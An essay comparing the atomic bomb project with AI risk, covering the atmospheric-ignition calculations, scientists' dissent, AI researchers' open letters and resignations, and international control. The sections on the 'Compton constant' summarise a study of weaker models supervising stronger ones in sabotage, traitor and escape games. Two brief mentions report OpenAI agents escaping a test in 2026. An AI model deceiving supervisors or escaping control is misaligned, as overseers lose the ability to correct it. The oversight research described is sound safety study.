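Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, so the report may not exactly match the reasoning of 1945.

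A fire keeps going only if it releases energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, reacting nuclei throw out fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them. Those nuclei pass some of this heat to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The three physicists calculated the rates of release and loss at each temperature to see whether release ever exceeded loss.

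Because they did not know the true reaction rate, they deliberately assumed a dangerous one. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched, that each reaction released the most energy plausible, and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even so, the energy losses were always larger than the gains.

The 1946 report called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". It fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at temperatures a little above 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times lower. The report also found that a much larger volume of hot air would lose additional energy through an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

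The report ended less confidently than it began. It concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but could not rule out the air burning in some more complicated way. It warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. It also called for more work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

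In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure such reactions. The young physicists who used it were not told what the data were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the physicists found that the nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

The worry returned in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, published an article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". The government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to check. Its director replied in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, with most of the reaction rates set at 10 to 1,000 times their measured values. In the simulation, the air added less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion before the reactions stopped. He also pointed out that stars have contained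 hot nitrogen for billions of years, and astronomers have seen no unexpected burning in them.

In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what it would take to ignite a planet. The oceans would need about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain, and igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

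### Three in a million

Three in a million was the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that Compton would accept, though many accounts give it as the physicists' estimate. The number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. In the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance had been "more than approximately three in one million", and Buck adds that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also treats three in a million as Compton's limit.

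Dudley repeated the number in 1975 as if it were an estimate. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. Bethe had been more cautious just after the war, when Time reported that he told a Senate committee ignition "seems extremely unlikely". But he was right that the physicists had not calculated a probability. The 1946 report gives a ratio of energy losses to gains of 1.6, which nobody can turn into a probability without knowing how likely the numbers behind it are to be wrong.

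Writers have also copied the figure carelessly. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher, though it calls the story apocryphal.

Compton may well have given Buck a limit of this kind. In his 1956 memoir he wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed never to make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. That rule is stricter than the limit of three in a million in Buck's article. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, not counting anyone born later.

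It was also a large decision for two physicists to make. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, looked for evidence that anyone had told Roosevelt or Truman about the danger and found none. According to Speer's memoirs, Hitler did hear of it and was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility of turning the earth into a glowing star.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but it was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *Experiment in Annihilation*, which relies on newspaper reports from that April, gives slightly lower figures for both the prediction and the result.

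The designers of the Castle Bravo test understood nuclear physics very well and had strong reasons to get the answer right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test to show that an argument can fail in its underlying theory, its model of the particular case, or its arithmetic. At Castle Bravo the theory was sound, but the model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

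Pessimistic assumptions don't protect against this kind of mistake, because Konopinski and his colleagues could exaggerate the rates only of reactions they had thought of. Their remark about some other way for the air to burn was therefore a serious caveat. An error as large as the one at Castle Bravo, in the dangerous direction, would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, although no real bomb heats the air enough to bring the factor that low.

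Ord and colleagues express the problem as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a calculation puts this at one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound. The total risk then depends on how likely catastrophe would be if the argument is unsound.

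| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Total chance, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 |

In the third row, more than 90 per cent of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A more precise calculation would hardly change the total, so looking for mistakes would be more useful. A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

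Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though no argument is certain, because most actions, such as dropping a pencil, have no plausible way of destroying the world. For actions that do, they recommend several independent arguments for safety, because it is unlikely that all of them are wrong. By 1975 physicists had three such arguments that the atmosphere would not ignite, based on the energy balance, the measured reaction rates and the behaviour of stars. In July 1945 they had relied mainly on the energy balance.

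### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying of the companies, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He calls the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant". According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would be an existential threat.

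Tegmark proposed the term with Engels and two other colleagues in a paper on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, an approach several companies hope to rely on. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. The games involved finding a hidden traitor, judging a debate, spotting sabotage in computer code and preventing an AI from escaping in a role-play.

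Engels and colleagues then rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 per cent of the points. For each game, they fitted lines showing how skill at each role rises with a model's general ability, and used them to estimate how often a supervisor would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

They also allowed the supervision to take place in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to work. Three steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time succeed together only 73 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

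| Game | Supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who picked the winner of a debate at random would be right half the time, so the highest of these is less encouraging than it looks.

The paper doesn't give a value for the Compton constant. Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rate in two of the games, but those were played between existing models, which the researchers had instructed to misbehave. Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified and say that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They hope that more realistic tests will eventually produce an estimate.

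They also point out that a single probability may not be enough, since companies will build one powerful model after another. If each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping control, it is more likely than not that at least one of the first seven will escape.

The 1946 report could use the known rate at which hot electrons radiate, and it could set an upper limit on the one important quantity that nobody had measured. Its doubtful assumptions all erred towards overstating the danger, which made a reassuring answer credible. By contrast, nobody has an upper limit on how well a superintelligence could deceive its supervisors, and the assumptions in the games might make the danger look either too large or too small. The games are useful for comparing methods of supervision, but they don't yet support a figure such as 90 per cent.

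### Probabilities without a theory

Most of the probabilities AI researchers give for catastrophe are personal judgements. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic to warn the public, Nautilus collected several from his colleagues and others in the field. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at about 50 per cent. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent from Dario Amodei and a negligible one from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton.

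These numbers don't all describe the same event or period, but that cannot explain a range from almost nothing to one half. Bethe and Teller also disagreed at first, but a calculation quickly settled the question. AI researchers have no calculation they would all accept. Irving doesn't expect his own estimate to fall below 10 per cent or rise above 90 per cent before the outcome is known.

Judgements can still be a reasonable basis for action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but that people have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the usual complaint about giving too much weight to tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities claimed are far from tiny.

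Ord's formula has a different effect when an expert puts the risk at 10 per cent, because allowing for a mistake in the reasoning could easily lower the total. Suppose there is an even chance that the expert's reasoning is wrong and that AI is perfectly safe. The risk is then 5 per cent, still more than 16,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. To bring it below that limit, someone would have to be almost certain that the worried researchers are wrong, and a general distrust of forecasts can't justify that much confidence.

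### A fear that proved empty

Opponents of federal AI regulation also cite the atmosphere scare, according to Peggy Noonan's column in Mint. They argue that physicists wrongly feared the first test would set the air on fire, and that today's warnings are likewise just the "exotic fears" that accompany every breakthrough. Noonan replies that only a few physicists had the fear and that Oppenheimer dropped it after others reviewed the calculations, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may bring disaster. LeCun's estimate shows that "all" is an exaggeration, but Noonan is right that the physicists had checked the calculations.

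The critics are right that a frightening mechanism and a worried expert are not enough to show that a danger is real. Some of the best physicists in the world took seriously a disaster that turned out to be impossible, and the disasters that AI researchers fear could turn out to be impossible too. But some of what worries AI researchers has already happened on a small scale, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, while nobody has ever seen air burn in the way the physicists feared.

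We know that the fear was groundless, but not because the test succeeded. Ord and colleagues describe a similar problem with the safety of particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One argument for their safety was that natural collisions of the same kind had never done so. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that anyone able to make this argument must live on a planet that survived, however dangerous such collisions are. By then, an accelerator on Long Island had been running for five years on the basis of a safety report that didn't account for this. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still found a negligible risk, less than one in a trillion a year.

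If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to cite it as a false alarm. The measured reaction rates are better evidence that the fear was unfounded, because they don't depend on whether anyone tested a bomb. An opponent of AI regulation who wants to use the comparison therefore needs similar measurements for AI, and so far nobody has any.

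## Scientists who objected and what they achieved

Physicists could settle among themselves whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Those who worried about an arms race, or about what the bomb would do to a city, had to persuade generals and heads of government, and during the war they failed. They did better in 1946, when they could speak openly and Congress was writing a law on atomic energy. AI researchers have mostly been free to speak, but many of those who warn about the technology keep building it.

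### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In early 1939 Leo Szilard tried to stop physicists outside Germany from publishing results that might lead to a bomb. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only one other physicist who had the idea before the discovery of fission. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to say nothing, but a bad cold delayed him.

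According to Physics Today (1976), even the physicists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries abhorred secrecy, because they thought science went wrong without open criticism. Fermi wanted to play down the chance of a chain reaction, whereas Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume one would occur. Fermi still agreed to delay publication, and the two men sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor not to print them yet.

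Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results, and his team published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The second article showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By then Fermi and Szilard had given up on secrecy and published too. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and began a nuclear project immediately afterwards.

Szilard had more success the next year, when Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor and this time did not publish. Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Germany but found much higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure. German physicists relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, though some historians think the army would have rejected pure graphite anyway because of its cost. The *Physical Review* also held back the report of plutonium's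 discovery, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues first submitted in January 1941, according to APS News (2024).

Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), gives her conclusion that Szilard probably slowed the German project. This may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also had a drawback, because the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov guessed from the silence that the Americans were working on a bomb.

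Szilard needed every laboratory that could make a discovery to keep it secret. His effort failed in 1939 because one refused, but by 1940 the war had given most of the others a reason to agree.

### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to Los Alamos. He did not try to stop the bomb, but he wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone used the weapon, without explaining how to make one. He hoped that talks about controlling it could then begin with some trust.

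Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's idea to Roosevelt early in 1944. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May went badly. Roosevelt was friendly when he met Bohr in August, but in September he and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, in the same agreement that named Japan as a possible target. They also wanted enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

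Bohr had reached Roosevelt and Churchill, the two people who could have carried out his proposal, which no other objector managed. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so secrecy protected less than Churchill thought, and Stalin might not have been very grateful to be told.

### Rotblat's departure

Bohr had more influence on other physicists, among them Joseph Rotblat, a Pole who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West.

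In a passage that Miller (2005) reprints, Rotblat explained that he had joined the bomb project only so that the Allies would have a bomb and could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He never meant anyone to drop it, "not even against the Germans".

In March 1944, Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat remembered a milder remark, in which Groves called this only one purpose of the project. Groves's 1954 testimony makes either version believable.

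James Chadwick, the head of the British team, then told Rotblat that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat dated this to October 1944, which surprised the historian interviewing him, because the Alsos mission had not yet found its evidence. But British intelligence had reached the same conclusion months earlier, so Rotblat's date may well be right.

When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could prove that many of the details were false, and the officer admitted the file was worthless, but he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and this was partly true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

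Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and because he had been ordered to keep silent, it could not start an argument among his colleagues. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

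### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. They had solved most of their own technical problems by then, and CERN Courier notes that their slower pace of work gave them time to discuss what would happen after the war.

In June a committee led by the physicist James Franck, which included Szilard and Seaborg, sent a report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The committee advised against an "early, unannounced attack against Japan" and proposed a demonstration in front of international observers. They argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement to control the weapon if it attacked by surprise. Stimson may never have read the report. Within days, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government they could think of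 no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 others at Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. They also warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", a phrase Schumann quotes in *Reflections on my trip to Los Alamos*. Nautilus puts the number of signatures between 70 and 155, probably because scientists at Oak Ridge signed similar petitions. Szilard sent his through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

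It is unclear how many people at Chicago agreed with Szilard. Ross (2025), in *We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests*, points out that only 15 per cent of the scientists there supported using the bomb without warning. That figure comes from a July poll of 150 people. The most popular answer, with 46 per cent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Some who chose it may have meant an attack on a city.

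### Why Los Alamos was quieter

Groves wanted people on the project to know only what their own jobs required. Oppenheimer won more freedom for Los Alamos, so the scientists there knew what they were building. But secrecy cut them off from the discussions in Chicago and hid the intelligence about Germany from nearly all of them.

Rotblat asked colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany why they had not left. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and felt that debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others hoped that a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these colleagues were a minority and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. The first answer closely matches Oppenheimer's remark about what is "technically sweet", though Rotblat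 published his account in 1985, when that remark was already famous.

Oppenheimer discouraged discussion of the wider consequences of the work. Ross says that when Robert Wilson raised them with him in 1943, Oppenheimer changed the subject to technical matters. Wilson later organised a meeting on the future of the project. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble, then came and dominated the meeting. He told the scientists that the coming conference to set up the United Nations would deal with the political questions.

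Szilard also sent his petition to Edward Teller, who did not circulate it. Teller replied that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He later claimed he had agreed with the petition and that Oppenheimer had talked him out of collecting signatures. By then Teller had fallen out with Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to blame him, but Wilson's account lends his claim some support. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled that he had trusted Oppenheimer to put reasonable ideas to the people in charge.

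### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima, the scientists could say publicly what they had worked on, and politicians wanted to hear from them. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to run the atomic energy program and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer supported it, but many younger scientists lobbied Congress against it and formed the groups that became the Federation of American Scientists.

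They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. That autumn William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, which displeased the War Department.

The scientists won the argument about who should control atomic energy, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put it under a civilian commission. But the same law imposed strict secrecy on atomic research, and the commission went on to build thousands of weapons. The scientists succeeded partly because they had a particular bill to defeat and could find members of Congress who already distrusted the army. Szilard had no such allies in July 1945, when he could not tell Congress that the bomb existed.

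### What the hearing of 1954 did

In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee opposed the hydrogen bomb through official channels, and five years later he lost his security clearance after a hearing, partly because of that opposition. Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography *American Prometheus*, thinks the hearing was a warning to all scientists not to stand up in politics as public intellectuals. He made this argument in a New York Times essay, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). The Union of Concerned Scientists goes further in its introduction to an interview with Bird, saying that scientists were silenced in politics for more than 60 years.

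By 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear tests, and in the 1960s Hans Bethe argued publicly against missile defences. A writer for the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, knew Bethe, Rotblat and several others who had worked on the first weapons. He recalls that all of them except Teller later supported arms control.

Oppenheimer's security hearing probably affected government advisers more than scientists in general. It showed that an adviser could lose his clearance over unwelcome advice, so those who kept theirs had good reason to disagree in private. Eisenhower brought more scientists into the White House after Sputnik, and some of them helped bring about the test ban of 1963, but they worked mostly out of public view.

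Bird's lesson for AI was that the public should have an informed discussion with the people who develop it, and that politicians should listen more to innovators such as Sam Altman. Altman is an odd choice as Oppenheimer's successor. The members of Oppenheimer's committee had no financial stake in the weapon they advised against, whereas Altman runs a company that sells AI. Politicians were also already listening to Altman, who had testified to the Senate two months before Bird's essay appeared. The lesson applies better to employees who know the models well and risk their jobs or shares by speaking out.

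### Withholding AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, because people might use it to produce fake news or spam in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already trained and released their own copy. Like Szilard in 1939, OpenAI could not stop others who were able to do the work from publishing it.

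Companies then became more secretive, though not mainly out of caution. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition as well as safety. The leading American companies now publish little about how they make their best models. They withhold far more than Szilard ever persuaded physicists to, but largely to keep it from business rivals. This secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking whether a model is safe. In 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety, which is closer to what it tried with GPT-2.

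### Open letters about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation headed by Max Tegmark, organised the first and third of these statements.

| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | To make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
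| October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI |

No leading company paused after the March 2023 letter, and Musk announced xAI that July. The companies kept working towards superintelligence after the October 2025 statement. Their chief executives had signed the May 2023 statement, but it did not commit them to any action.

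In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. The employees wanted tools that would let everyone slow down together, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and more people signed over the following days.

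Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Others who signed the open letter were much less sure. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi praised the letter's careful wording, which let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down.

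The wording helps explain why so many senior people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A rough equivalent would have been Oppenheimer signing Szilard's petition.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman suggested the same day that companies might have to pace development. In September, however, President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei had called for in an essay. The employees had asked for a way to slow everyone, but Anthropic's delay in November slowed only Anthropic.

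### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. The Indian Express's *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes one reader's reply: "We are building the bomb again only this time, it thinks."

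Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", such as agreements between companies to slow down or a temporary ban on making models more capable. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners.

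Several colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", though he was agreeing about the danger and not that Anthropic was irresponsible. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger added that current models were not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

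Campaigners protested outside Downing Street in London on 16 September. Amodei had published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for it, so we can't tell whether the resignation influenced him.

### Leaving and staying

AI researchers have objected earlier than most of the bomb's builders did. Coxon told CNN that the models of the time posed no risk of extinction, whereas the final version of Szilard's petition is dated the day after the Trinity test. AI researchers can also speak more freely than Rotblat could, although doing so has sometimes cost them money. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it and threatened to take back their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

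An unhappy AI researcher can also change employers, as Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But this does little to slow the race, because it moves a skilled person from one competitor to another.

Many AI researchers own shares in their companies, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos had no shares in the bomb. Owning shares gives researchers a reason to stay. It also gives outsiders a reason to doubt their warnings, since talk of immense power can advertise a product. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Drake Thomas kept his safety job there, though he may well have been sincere when he wrote, according to Nautilus, that he would "burn my equity to the ground" to raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 per cent.

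People who stay often argue that if careful researchers leave, less careful ones will replace them. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, Coxon describes Anthropic's version as "no one else will act responsibly". The argument holds only if the careful person can make the work safer and a replacement would do this less well.

Rotblat was measuring the gamma rays that fission gives off. He could not make the bomb safer in that job, and he had no say in how the government would use it. A physicist with no scruples could have made the same measurements with the same result. If Rotblat had stayed until 1945, he could have joined other scientists' protests, but those changed nothing. He gave up almost no influence by leaving, and he later had far more as a campaigner.

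The argument is stronger for someone like Hubinger, because Anthropic's next model might be more dangerous if a less capable or less honest person tested it. It is weak for researchers like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. He wants progress to slow down, so it would suit him if Anthropic replaced him with someone worse at pretraining.

Both sides usually imagine one person leaving at a time. The Manhattan Project could easily do without Rotblat, but it would have been in trouble if Bethe, Fermi and fifty others had gone with him. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave together, but AI researchers have not yet made a similar threat over safety.

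Rotblat also had a clear point at which to leave. He had joined because Germany might build a bomb, and he left when he learned that it wasn't going to. A researcher who stays so that someone less careful doesn't take the job has no such point, because there will always be someone less careful.

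## International control and deterrence

The scientists who campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy in 1946 also wanted international control, under which a world body would own, license or inspect the dangerous parts of the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a version at the United Nations that summer, but neither would accept the other's. States later settled for inspections, which have worked fairly well for uranium and plutonium. Some people now hope that inspections could also work for computer chips, while others expect rival states to restrain each other with threats.

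### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, to work out a plan for international control. Lilienthal ran a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Los Alamos National Laboratory cites, traces the philosophy of their report largely to Oppenheimer.

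In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that outlawing atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check, the idea most people had first, would not be a sufficient safeguard. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also noted that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

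The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that made material suitable for bombs. It would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them. Countries could do safer work themselves under licence, such as running power stations on uranium that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing uranium in this way is impossible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, but people believed at the time that it could be done.

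International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Under an ordinary ban, a country with a uranium plant could claim it wanted electricity. The consultants' plan barred countries from owning such plants, so finding one would be enough to show a violation, whatever the country said it was for. The consultants wanted these "danger signals" to come early enough for other countries to act.

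*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the passage reprinted by Atomic Archive, also proposes a safeguard in case international control failed. The Authority's plants and stockpiles would be distributed among countries to keep a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have some too. A country could still build a bomb after a seizure, but it could not do so by surprise.

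All this depended on uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that the problem would be much harder if someone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also wrote that nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future. Hydrogen bombs soon did so, but they need fission bombs to ignite them, so controlling uranium would have covered them too.

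The plan was vaguest about the American bombs. The United States would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the country to stop making weapons.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment). He had refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and had made their plan much tougher.

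Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country would be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. He left mining and refining to private companies. He wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

The argument over the veto got most of the attention, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The survey was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to stay in the game. The United States could have taken the information and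 then refused to give up its bombs.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, when only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

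### Whether the offer was sincere

Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their plan, but the people who presented it to the United Nations were much less committed to it. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions, because they expected the American monopoly to last. That expectation was odd, since Carl Shulman, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, calculates that the Soviet economy in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

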